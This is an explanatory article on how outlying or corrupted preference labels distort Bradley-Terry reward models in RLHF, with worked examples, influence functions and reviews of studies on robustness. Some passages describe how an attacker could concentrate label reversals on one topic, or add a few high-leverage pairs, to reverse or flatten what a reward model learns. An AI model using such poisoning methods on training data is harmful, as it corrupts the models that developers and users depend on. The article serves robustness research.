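# How outlying preference labels distort reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss

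## Reward models, the Bradley-Terry loss and outlying comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score, the reward, to a response written by a language model. Developers use these scores to train chatbots towards answers that people prefer, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To train the reward model, people, or AI systems standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt and label one as better. Training then pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Some labels are wrong because labellers tire, misread their instructions or miss a factual error, and a few labellers may mislabel on purpose. Researchers disagree about how these errors affect the finished model. Much of the disagreement concerns the usual training loss, which comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton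 Terry published in 1952.

### From two responses to a predicted preference

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking one of them as better. Suppose the prompt asks at what temperature water boils on a high mountain. One response is short and correct, and the other is longer, fluent and wrong. A labeller marks the short one as better. The label doesn't record how much better the short response was, or why. Developers accept this because comparisons are easy to make. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a labeller who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say confidently which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

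The standard reward model starts from a language model and adds a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number, the reward (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It scores each response separately, with the prompt as context. The reward margin is the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the other. A negative margin means the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label.

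The Bradley-Terry model converts a difference in reward into a probability. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), gives

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this model to learn rewards from people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, and likened it to the Elo ratings of chess players. As with Elo ratings, only gaps matter. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, so a reward of 3 is neither good nor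 bad in itself.

### The loss as logistic regression

The loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. If pair i has reward margin mᵢ, the model gives its label the probability σ(mᵢ). Treating the labels as independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign and dividing by the number of pairs n gives a quantity to minimise:

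Loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(mᵢ) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)).

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a margin of 0, 2.13 at −2 and 5.01 at −5. For a badly misranked pair, the loss grows almost linearly as the margin falls and never levels off. Concerns about outliers start from this shape, because the slope of the curve determines how strongly each pair moves the model.

A linear reward has the form r = w·φ, where φ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response, and the reward vector w holds one weight per feature. The margin is then w·d, where the labelled difference d is the features of the response labelled better minus those of the other response. Substituting w·d into the loss gives logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace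 this linear version to work by Springall in 1973. Zhao describes reward-model training in general as "logistic regression on reward differences", which also holds for neural networks. Training a network also changes the features, so the linear version is exact only when all layers before the last are frozen.

### What corruption can do to the reward vector

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss has no intercept, so mislabeled comparisons can't shift its threshold. A spam filter built on logistic regression normally does have one, and its threshold can shift if a lot of spam is mislabeled as legitimate. In the reward model, the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A must add up to 1, so swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the predicted log-odds. Suppose the log-odds were w·z + b, where z is the features of A minus those of B and b is an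 offset. After the swap they would be −w·z + b, which is the negative of the original only if b is zero. Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference, because it enters both scores and cancels.

The decision boundary is the set of response pairs to which the model gives equal reward. For a linear reward it consists of the points where w·z = 0, a flat surface at right angles to w that passes through the origin of the space of feature differences. The origin stands for two responses with identical features, where any prediction other than 50% would make no sense. Reversing a label replaces d with −d, its mirror image through that origin. Corruption can therefore shorten the reward vector, turn it or reverse it outright, but cannot add an offset. (It can also lengthen the vector, if the altered labels happen to make the data look more consistent than it was.)

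An invented example shows the difference. Suppose responses have two features, correctness and length, and the reward we want to learn depends only on correctness. In pair A, the better response is one unit more correct and the same length, so its labelled difference is (1, 0). In pair B, the better response is half a unit more correct and one unit shorter, so its labelled difference is (0.5, −1).

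| Reward vector | Margin on pair A (predicted probability) | Margin on pair B (predicted probability) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted: (2, 0) | 2.0 (88%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Shortened: (1, 0) | 1.0 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| Turned: (1.6, 1.2) | 1.6 (83%) | −0.4 (40%) |
| Reversed: (−2, 0) | −2.0 (12%) | −1.0 (27%) |

The shortened vector still ranks both pairs correctly. The turned vector is as long as the intended one and barely changes the result for pair A, but it ranks pair B incorrectly. A test set of pairs like A would not reveal this error.

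Position bias, the habit of favouring whichever response appears first, acts as an offset in the raw annotations, adding to the reward gap when the better response comes first and subtracting from it when that response comes second. If the gap is 2 and the bias is worth 1 on the same scale, the labeller picks the better response 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. With random ordering, the average is 84%, compared with 88% for an unbiased labeller. The reward model's input does not include the response's position, so the model cannot reproduce the bias and learns a smaller gap instead.

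### Surprising labels that are not corrupt

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for labels that contradict the true order. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each labeller adds a personal bias to the true value of each response, then compares the totals. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that a label contradicts the true order is then 27% at a reward gap of 1, 12% at a gap of 2 and about 0.25% at a gap of 6.

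Near-ties are common when both responses come from the same language model, so the total can be large. In an example that Sun and colleagues work out, labellers mark only about 67.5% of pairs correctly although nobody has tampered with anything. That figure fits normally distributed reward gaps with a standard deviation of 1. (The paper gives that spread to the individual rewards, which would put the share nearer 72.5%.)

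Outlying labels also carry information. If every label agreed with the true order, a longer reward vector would always lower the loss, so maximum likelihood would lengthen it without limit. How often labels contradict the true order at each reward gap determines the vector's length. Deleting every surprising label would therefore make the reward model overconfident.

The plain Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes on close comparisons but gives almost no probability to a careless click on an easy one. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero as the reward gap becomes extreme. At a gap of 6, their version puts the chance of a wrong label at about 5.2%, roughly twenty times the plain model's figure.

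An outlier is a pair whose label contradicts the reward that explains most other pairs, whether the cause is an honest close call, a slip, a minority taste or sabotage. A clean pair, or inlier, is one whose label agrees with the reward one wants to learn. These two rewards can differ. If most labellers favour long answers regardless of quality, a label that favours a longer but worse answer is wrong, but the pair is not an outlier.

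### How errors choose their pairs

The effect of label errors depends on how many there are and which pairs they affect. The simplest assumption is random flips, which reverse every pair's label with the same probability. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) defines them by a flip rate ε, the share of pairs with a reversed label, and requires it to be below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it they favour the wrong order. If the true margin is m, random flips reduce the probability of seeing the correct label from σ(m) to (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). With m = 4 and a flip rate of 10%, this probability drops from 98.2% to 88.6%, and the log-odds drop from 4 to about 2.05 but stay positive. The 10% chance of a random answer in Christiano and colleagues' model is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%, since half of all random answers are correct.

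Patterned errors are reversals whose probability depends on the content of the pair, so a reward model can learn the pattern. In Zhao's example, annotators often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, and a reward model may learn from this that length itself is good. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) created patterned errors for simulated robots with a "myopic" labeller. It gives the last moment of a clip full weight and discounts earlier moments by a factor of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 per step, so it can rate a robot that stumbles early and finishes well above one that runs steadily and slips at the end.

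Label errors can depend on content without being dangerous, though. Another labeller in the same experiments chooses correctly with probability σ(gap/τ), where τ is 1, 2 or 3. At a gap of 2, raising τ from 1 to 3 increases the share of wrong labels from 12% to 34%. Mistakes are most common on close pairs, but the labels still follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with every true reward divided by τ. At τ = 1, the errors are just the randomness already included in the Bradley-Terry model. In the linear case, a τ above 1 shortens the reward vector without changing its direction.

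Worst-case contamination makes no assumptions about how the errors arise. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who inspects the dataset and then alters up to a chosen fraction of the pairs in any way, including the features of the responses as well as the labels. The same percentage of altered pairs can have very different effects under this definition and under random flips. If 5% of the labels in a dataset of 10,000 pairs are flipped at random, each reasonably large topic still has about nineteen correct labels for every wrong one. An attacker could instead concentrate all 500 reversals on one topic and reverse every preference the model learns there.

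Bukharin and colleagues' theory assumes something close to this worst case. They add a separate perturbation to each pair's reward gap before applying the sigmoid, and assume that it is zero for most pairs but can take arbitrary values for the rest. How often each kind of error occurs in real preference data has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from any of these definitions.

### Lost margin and lost order

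A reward model underfits clean pairs when it does worse on them than it would have if trained on clean pairs alone. The model may still rank a pair correctly but by a smaller gap, as the shortened vector does in the table (lost margin), or it may now rank the pair wrongly (lost order). Pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the response labelled better, reflects lost order but not lost margin.

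Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, and that calibrated probabilities are harder to achieve and often unnecessary. That is clearly right when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is less clearly right for RLHF, which usually maximises the reward r minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting language model. The best policy under that objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Halving every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling β, and the language model moves less. A developer can correct for uniformly smaller reward differences by lowering β, but changing β cannot correct a wrong ranking.

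Training only on clean pairs also removes close comparisons in which annotators sincerely chose the weaker response. Those comparisons keep the margins finite, so a model trained without them may be overconfident, and some of the margin lost relative to that model is not damage.

Many experiments on label errors use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO inverts the exp(r/β) formula. If a language model π is the best policy for some reward, that reward must equal β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt x, where y is the response and π_ref is the starting model. The extra term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the difference goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO thus treats the language model as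 an implicit reward model, with scaled log-probability ratios as rewards, and a wrong label enters its loss just as it enters an ordinary reward model's. However, experiments with DPO often measure the effect of wrong labels on these rewards less directly. Bukharin and colleagues, for instance, had the language model Claude 3 judge the text that their DPO-trained models produced, which doesn't show whether wrong labels shrank the reward gaps between responses or changed how the responses ranked.

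Researchers have proposed three competing accounts of how wrong labels affect reward models. The first, which Bukharin and colleagues put forward in a brief remark without proof, is that the standard loss gives outliers so much influence that the model underfits the clean majority and its decision boundary becomes distorted. The second is that random errors shrink the model's margins but leave its ranking of responses intact. The third is that large models have enough capacity to memorise wrong labels individually, without learning a general rule that explains them.

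## The view that outliers pull the fit away from clean pairs

This view comes from Remark 3.2, a three-sentence passage in the paper by Bukharin and colleagues. They suggest that a model can lower its total loss by partly fitting the outliers, even though it then fits the clean pairs less well. In their discussion, they apply the same reasoning to regions where the true reward changes abruptly.

The paper never tests the remark directly. Its experiments assess only the behaviour of the trained robots and language models. The appendix mentions a held-out set of summarisation preferences for measuring accuracy, but it gives no accuracy figure and reports nothing about margins on clean pairs. The main theorem bounds the error of the paper's own method, which fits a separate correction for each pair, but doesn't show that the standard loss must do worse. The shape of the standard loss still supports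 much of the remark.

### Pair weight and leverage

For a linear reward, the margin on a pair is m = w·d and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −σ(−m), and the derivative of the margin with respect to w is d. By the chain rule,

gradient for one pair = −σ(−m) · d.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each pair pushes the reward vector towards its labelled difference d with a strength proportional to σ(−m), the pair weight. This weight is 0.02 when the model scores the preferred response 4 higher than the rejected one (m = 4), 0.50 when the scores are equal, and 0.98 when it scores the preferred response 4 lower (m = −4).

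The pair weight never exceeds 1, so the Bradley-Terry loss is much less sensitive to outliers than squared error, under which a point's pull grows with its distance from the fitted line and a single bad point can move the line arbitrarily far. However, an outlier's pull never fades. A pair that the model ranks against its label by a margin of 20 keeps a weight of almost exactly 1 for the rest of training, while the weights of the clean pairs shrink as the model learns them. When clean pairs have a margin of 4 and an outlier has a margin of −4, the outlier's weight is about 55 times that of a clean pair.

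Training converges when the pairs' gradient contributions cancel, so that Σ σ(−mᵢ) dᵢ = 0. Clean pairs can balance the outliers only if their weights σ(−mᵢ) don't become negligible, which requires their margins mᵢ to stay modest.

The second factor in the gradient is the labelled difference, whose length the sigmoid does not limit. If two responses lie ten times as far apart in the model's features as another two, their pair contributes a gradient ten times as large at the same pair weight. Statisticians call this leverage. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, makes the same distinction for ordinary logistic regression: a data point can be influential because its response variable is wrong or because its explanatory variables are extreme, and a robust method has to limit both. Leverage cannot vary in Bukharin and colleagues' theorem, because it gives every response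 its own reward parameter, so all labelled differences have the same length, √2.

### Ten outliers against a hundred clean pairs

Suppose the reward depends on one feature, with slope t. In each of 100 clean pairs, the response labelled better has one unit more of the feature, so the labelled difference is 1. Another 10 pairs are outliers with a labelled difference of −L: the response labelled better has L units less. The margins are t on the clean pairs and −Lt on the outliers. The pushes cancel when

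100 σ(−t) = 10 L σ(Lt).

| L | Fitted slope t | Predicted probability on clean pairs | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of an outlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.30 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 72% | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 58% | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 49% | 0.51 | 0.26 |

With L = 1 the outliers are ordinary flipped labels. Of the 110 labels, 100 favour the response with more of the feature, and the model predicts the same share, 91%, so it is hard to call this a distortion. Without the outliers, the fit would have no finite slope.

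Remark 3.2 is much better supported when L = 3. All 100 labels on pairs one unit apart now agree, yet the model gives them a probability of only 72%. If the slope stayed at 2.30, the clean pairs would contribute 9.5 to the total loss and the ten outliers 69.1. Lowering the slope to 0.93 raises the clean pairs' loss to 33.2 but cuts the outliers' to 28.5, so the total falls from 78.6 to 61.7. Minimising the total loss therefore worsens the fit to the clean pairs, as the remark describes.

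Outliers shrink the margins on clean pairs well before they change the ranking, so pairwise accuracy on these pairs stays at 100% and then drops abruptly to 0%. The model orders every clean pair correctly until L reaches 10, where the slope is zero. Beyond that, the slope is negative and the model ranks all 100 clean pairs wrongly, although only by a margin of about 0.05.

At a slope of zero, every pair has weight 0.5, so the net push on the slope is half the sum of the labelled differences, here (100 − 10L)/2. Because the loss is convex, the fitted slope has the same sign as this sum, which puts the tipping point at L = 10. In a one-feature reward model, each pair therefore influences the sign of the slope in proportion to its leverage.

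These outliers are extreme, though. In a one-feature model, the pairs with the most leverage also have the largest reward gaps, so they should be the easiest to label. If labeling errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula with a slope of 2.30, people would mislabel a pair ten units apart about once in ten billion times. Such an outlier is more likely to come from a slip, sabotage or a good reason for the preference that the model's features don't capture.

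Bukharin and colleagues simulated errors of this kind with an "irrational" labeller that reverses the pairs with the largest true reward gaps in each batch of 64. The table gives the performance of robots trained with the standard loss as a fraction of their performance when trained on the true reward.

| Simulated robot | 6.25% of pairs reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
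| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Ant | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Hopper | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

For two of the three robots, performance held up fairly well until the share of reversed pairs rose from an eighth to a quarter. The one-feature model may explain this. If the feature is the true reward gap itself and the gaps follow a normal distribution, the widest eighth of pairs holds about 31% of the total gap, so reversing those pairs leaves the sum of labelled differences positive. The widest quarter holds about 52%, so reversing it makes the sum slightly negative. Reversing a random quarter would only halve the sum. The agreement with the experiment may be a coincidence, because the paper doesn't report how the gaps were distributed, and the reward model was a small neural network that the researchers retrained as the robot's behaviour changed.

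The collapse probably involves rewards in the wrong order as well as smaller gaps between them. According to the appendix, the algorithm that trained the robots normalises its learning signal, so shrinking all rewards by the same factor should have changed little. But HalfCheetah and Ant lost little at 6.25%, which counts against the strongest reading of the remark, because even errors on the clearest pairs did limited harm when there were few of them.

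### The influence of one added pair

An influence function estimates how much the fitted parameters would move if one extra pair entered the training data. Let ŵ be the reward vector that minimises the average loss over n pairs, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves around ŵ. For the Bradley-Terry loss with linear rewards,

H = (1/n) Σ σ(mᵢ) σ(−mᵢ) dᵢ dᵢᵀ.

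An added pair with margin m and labelled difference d pushes the vector by σ(−m)d, and the other pairs resist according to the curvature. To first order, the vector moves by

change in ŵ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ σ(−m) d.

This is the inverse Hessian times the pair's gradient, with the sign reversed because the fit moves downhill. It adds a third factor, the curvature of the loss, to pair weight and leverage. The loss is nearly flat in directions where few pairs differ, or where the model is already confident about the pairs that do. H is small in those directions and its inverse is large, so the same wrong label moves the model further.

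In the fit with L = 1, the slope is 2.30. If an eleventh outlier is added and it is an ordinary flipped pair, the formula predicts that the slope will drop by 0.10, and the exact drop is 0.095. If the new outlier instead has a labelled difference of −10, the predicted drop is 1.10 and the exact drop is 0.80. The formula overestimates the drop because the loss becomes more curved as the slope falls. This outlier lowers the probability on clean pairs from 91% to 82%, about as much as adding twelve ordinary flipped pairs would, even though its pair weight is barely higher than theirs.

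If the labelled difference stays fixed while the model disagrees more and more strongly with the label, the pair weight approaches 1 and the influence approaches H⁻¹d/n, which is finite but not zero. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, derive the corresponding result for DPO, where the gradient is the pair weight times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. When a label is flipped, the pair's influence tends to a non-zero constant as the reward of the response marked as worse goes to infinity. With a redescending loss, that limit is zero, so the influence of the most implausible labels vanishes. The DPO loss is not redescending, and neither is the Bradley-Terry loss, whose pair weight has the same form.

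Because the pair weight can't exceed 1, the influence of a single ordinary outlier shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of pairs n grows. This limit offers less protection against a constant share of outliers. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 10,000 outliers, each outlier moves the fit only slightly, but their effects add up. If the dataset doubles and the share of outliers stays the same, their combined effect relative to the clean pairs doesn't change. Collecting more data of the same quality therefore makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it back to where clean labels alone would have put it.

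### Logistic regression that breaks down to zero

Statisticians have studied the extreme version of this problem for ordinary logistic regression, asking how many bad observations it takes to make an estimate useless. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that, contrary to an earlier claim, added outliers cannot drive the logistic estimate to infinity. Outliers can, however, drive its slopes to zero.

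The first half of the result assumes that no choice of coefficients fits all the original labels perfectly, so every direction for the coefficients misclassifies at least one original observation. As the coefficients grow in that direction, the loss on that observation alone eventually exceeds the total loss at zero, which is log 2 per observation. Very large coefficients therefore cannot minimize the loss, wherever the outliers lie.

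The second half uses outliers to penalise every vector that isn't short, and this method applies directly to preference pairs. For each feature, we add two pairs with very long labelled differences along that feature, one pointing each way. Any reward vector of appreciable length then has a large negative margin on at least one of these pairs, and the loss on that pair exceeds the total loss of a zero vector. A reward vector close to zero therefore minimises the loss, with predictions close to 50% everywhere. Two outliers per feature are enough, however large the original dataset. Similarly, as L grows in the one-feature example, the slope turns slightly negative after L = 10 and then gradually returns towards zero.

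For a score layer with 2,048 inputs, twice the number of features is 4,096. That many outlying pairs, about 5% of a dataset of 80,000, would be enough to flatten the reward in all directions at once. Flattening it in only one direction takes far fewer.

Croux and colleagues use the term "bad leverage points" for the harmful observations, which lie far out in feature space and carry the wrong label. Points equally far out with the right label do almost no harm, because their loss is already near zero. In a dataset on blood-vessel constriction, with 39 observations and two explanatory variables, moving a single bad leverage point outwards pushed both slopes towards zero. The share of observations classified correctly could fall close to 50%, no better than guessing. In a simulation, the researchers added 11 mislabelled outliers, drawn from a distribution with ten times the variance, to each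 of 1,000 samples of 100 observations. The estimated slopes became badly biased, and the model classified fewer of the original observations correctly.

They also point out that shrinkage to zero is harder to detect than divergence to infinity. When logistic coefficients diverge, their standard errors do too, which alerts an analyst to the problem. The standard errors give no such warning when the coefficients shrink to zero. A developer who looks only at a reward model's typical margins has a similar problem, since small margins could equally mean that the responses were close in quality.

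Smaller amounts of contamination have less predictable effects. In Victoria-Feser's simulations, with two normally distributed variables and samples of 50 or 100, flipping 1% of the responses was sometimes enough to bias the standard estimate. With a different set of true coefficients, some estimates remained almost unbiased even with 5% flipped. She also changed individual values of one variable to 10, which is ten standard deviations from its mean. One such value in 100 observations could bias the estimates, including the coefficient of the other variable. The bias again depended strongly on the true coefficients, and she had no explanation for this.

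When outliers shrink the reward margin between two responses, the model can also lose their correct order if training penalises large weights. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) demonstrates this using the lasso, a method whose penalty sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, on data with one relevant variable and 999 irrelevant ones. As the number of outliers rises from 0 to 5 to 10, the relevant variable's coefficient shrinks until it is hard to distinguish from the noise. A reward model also has thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to any given preference, so noise can obscure a weakened signal there too.

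Leverage can also distort the fit without a large negative margin. A pair may have a very long labelled difference at right angles to the current reward vector. Its margin is then 0 and its pair weight 0.5, like those of a closely matched pair, but it produces a large gradient in a direction to which the model has so far given no weight. This may help explain why a logistic estimator with a loss designed to resist outliers can still have an unbounded influence function, a result that *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models* (2019) attributes to Croux and Haesbroeck.

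### Leverage in neural reward models

These results assume fixed features and allow outliers to lie arbitrarily far out. Neither assumption holds exactly for a reward model built on a language model. Llama and Gemma models, for example, normalise their final representation before it reaches the score layer, which limits how far apart the representations of two responses can be. This also limits leverage, so the practical question is how much leverage varies between pairs within that limit.

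Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, split the Bradley-Terry gradient of a neural reward model into prediction error, which is the pair weight, and representation distance, the distance between the two responses' final-layer representations. For the score layer, the size of the gradient is exactly the product of the two. For the layers below, the product times a constant is only an upper limit, which assumes that similar representations respond similarly to changes in the parameters. The researchers therefore also measured the gradients and found that, among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew systematically with representation distance.

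Leverage also differed between subjects. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. One example compares correct code with a nearly identical version that contains a logical error. The responses in safety and general chat pairs were much farther apart, as when one refuses a harmful request and the other complies. This suggests that a wrong label on a refusal would move the model more than a wrong label on a subtle coding error, even if both labels contradicted the model's predictions equally strongly. Xie and colleagues did not test this by adding wrong labels.

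The researchers did test the effect of evening out leverage. Their method, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its representation distance and multiplies it by a running average of that distance to keep the overall scale of training the same. They trained two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs was 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points higher than with the standard loss, and average accuracy was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher. Most of the additional correct rankings were on pairs with small representation distances.

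Leverage thus affects what a real reward model learns, and the standard loss can make it underfit pairs that lie close together. But neither dataset contained deliberately added errors, so the improvement could come entirely from giving more weight to subtle, correctly labelled pairs. Evening out leverage also does harm when a distant pair is informative. With Llama trained on the Skywork dataset, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8% on chat pairs and from 89.9% to 88.8% on safety pairs.

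Two common training techniques did not match NormBT. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, raised Gemma's average accuracy on one dataset from 72.3% to 72.7%, compared with 73.6% for NormBT. This clipping scales down the combined gradient of a whole batch, so a pair with high leverage keeps its share of the update. Adding a normalisation step before the score layer left the average unchanged. It controlled the overall scale of the representations, but the two responses in some pairs still lay much farther apart than in others.

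### Measuring the effect of real training pairs

Computing an influence function directly for a large reward model is impractical, because the Hessian of a model with 9 billion parameters is a 9-billion-by-9-billion matrix. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead estimated the effect of individual training pairs from small changes to a trained model's parameters. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork preference dataset, then generated many variants of it by taking gradient steps with added random noise, keeping the parameters close to their trained values. They recorded each variant's loss on the training pairs and on a benchmark.

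Giving a training pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss if the versions that fit the pair well also tend to do well on the benchmark, and raise it if they tend to do worse. The estimate is the negative covariance between the benchmark loss and the pair's loss, measured relative to the average training loss. This is closely related to the classical formula. When the loss is roughly quadratic near the trained model, the spread of the altered parameters is proportional to the inverse Hessian, so the covariance contains the same product of H⁻¹ and the pair's gradient.

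Wang and colleagues made these estimates for 74,508 pairs. Their benchmark, RM-Bench, varies the style of responses independently of their correctness. In its Easy comparisons, the better response is longer or more elaborately formatted, and in its Hard comparisons, the worse one is. Pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter stylistic bias, tended to raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Hard ones. A training pair can therefore help the model on some clean pairs and hurt it on others.

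To make the model rely less on style, the researchers then used the estimates to reweight every training pair and retrained the model. They swapped the labels of pairs whose calculated weight was negative, which made up 5.3% of the dataset. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and accuracy on Easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%.

As a side effect, accuracy on Easy comparisons involving safety-related prompts that a model ought to answer dropped by 44.1 points, from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected 2,112 training pairs, 2.8% of the dataset, in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred response was at least twice as long. The new weights averaged 0.27 for this group, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of the group had swapped labels. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank to 13.3 points.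 The treatment of this small group therefore accounted for about 31 points of accuracy on one kind of prompt, while overall accuracy on Hard comparisons hardly changed.

This is the best evidence here that a few per cent of the training pairs can decide how a large reward model ranks a particular kind of response. It supports Remark 3.2 only indirectly, because the reset restored both the weight of pairs that taught the model something useful and the original labels of those that had been swapped. The estimates are also rough. The researchers note that theory gives little assurance that their sampling was accurate, and that they changed the weights too much for a first-order formula to predict more than the direction of the effect. The estimates took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 processors. Because the study aimed to remove stylistic bias, it grouped pairs by features such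 as length, refusals and source dataset, and did not compare the influence of correct and incorrect labels.

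## The view that random errors cost confidence but not ranking

The most damaging outliers in the last section were concentrated either in pairs with high leverage or in one kind of prompt. Random flips are equally likely on every pair, so when the flip rate is below one half, the labels on any kind of pair still favour the better response on average. According to the second view, a reward model trained on such labels predicts less extreme probabilities but keeps the responses in the right order. A short calculation proves this for a model flexible enough to fit any preference probability, but it can fail for a linear model.

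### How flips shrink a margin

Suppose that without flips a label would favour response A over response B with probability p. Flips at rate ε change this to

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

At margin m, the expected loss on this kind of pair is −p′ log σ(m) − (1 − p′) log σ(−m). Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p′, which is zero when the predicted probability σ(m) equals p′. If the model can give the pair any margin, the fitted margin is therefore the log-odds of p′, log(p′/(1 − p′)).

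| True margin (probability) | Fitted margin, 10% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 (70%) | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 2.20 (90%) | 1.52 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 4.60 (99%) | 2.11 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Random flips shrink the margins of strong preferences most. With 10% of labels flipped, the margin of 4.60 loses more than half its size and the margin of 0.85 loses about a fifth. Close to a tie, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the margin by roughly 1 − 2ε. No fitted margin can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), because a share ε of the labels contradicts even a unanimous preference. This limit held the slope at 2.30 in the last section, where the ten ordinary flipped labels made up one label in eleven, so ε was 1/11 and the limit was log 10, or 2.30.

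The order stays the same because p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). For any ε below ½, p′ is on the same side of ½ as p, and a larger p gives a larger p′.

Such a model underfits the clean pairs but is perfectly calibrated to its training labels. Where it predicts 66%, 66% of those labels agree. The loss works as intended by recovering the probabilities behind the labels, which the flips changed.

Lowering the RLHF penalty β doesn't fully correct for the shrinkage, because large margins shrink proportionally more than small ones. In the table, the largest true margin is 5.4 times the smallest, but with 10% of the labels flipped, the ratio is only 3.2. RLHF then gives the language model too little incentive to prefer an excellent response over one that is only a slight improvement.

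### One reward for each response

The calculation so far lets every pair have its own margin, but a reward model gives each response a single score, so its margins have to add up. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, A must lead C by 4.39 (all figures here are rounded). With 10% flips, the ideal margins become 1.52 for A over B, 1.52 for B over C and 2.09 for A over C. The first two add up to 3.03, not 2.09, so no set of rewards can match all three, and the fit has to compromise.

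*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows when the compromise preserves the ranking of responses. Its theorem covers labels affected by "hidden context", meaning anything that influences the labels but is not in the model's input, such as an annotator's identity or carelessness. If every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared and the reward can take any value for each response, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of winning against the alternatives. This is because each response's predicted average win rate matches its observed one at the minimum of the loss, and a higher win rate requires a higher reward.

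Flipping labels at random with probability ε changes a Borda count of B to ε + (1 − 2ε)B, the same formula as for a single pair. The ranking therefore stays the same for any flip rate below one half, even though the rewards no longer fit the margins exactly.

The proof needs equal numbers of comparisons, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which restates it, warns that the result may fail without them. A small example shows such a failure. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 4, 3.5, 2 and 0, and annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. At a flip rate of 10%, A's fitted lead over D drops from 4 to 2.05. C's lead over D drops from 2 to 1.42 and B's lead over C from 1.5 to 1.12, which puts B 2.54 above D. B now outranks A, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, because random flips shrink the single large gap between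 A and D by a greater proportion than the two smaller gaps that separate B from D.

Many preference datasets are even more uneven, with each response compared only once. The model's ranking of responses from different pairs then depends on how it generalises from similar text.

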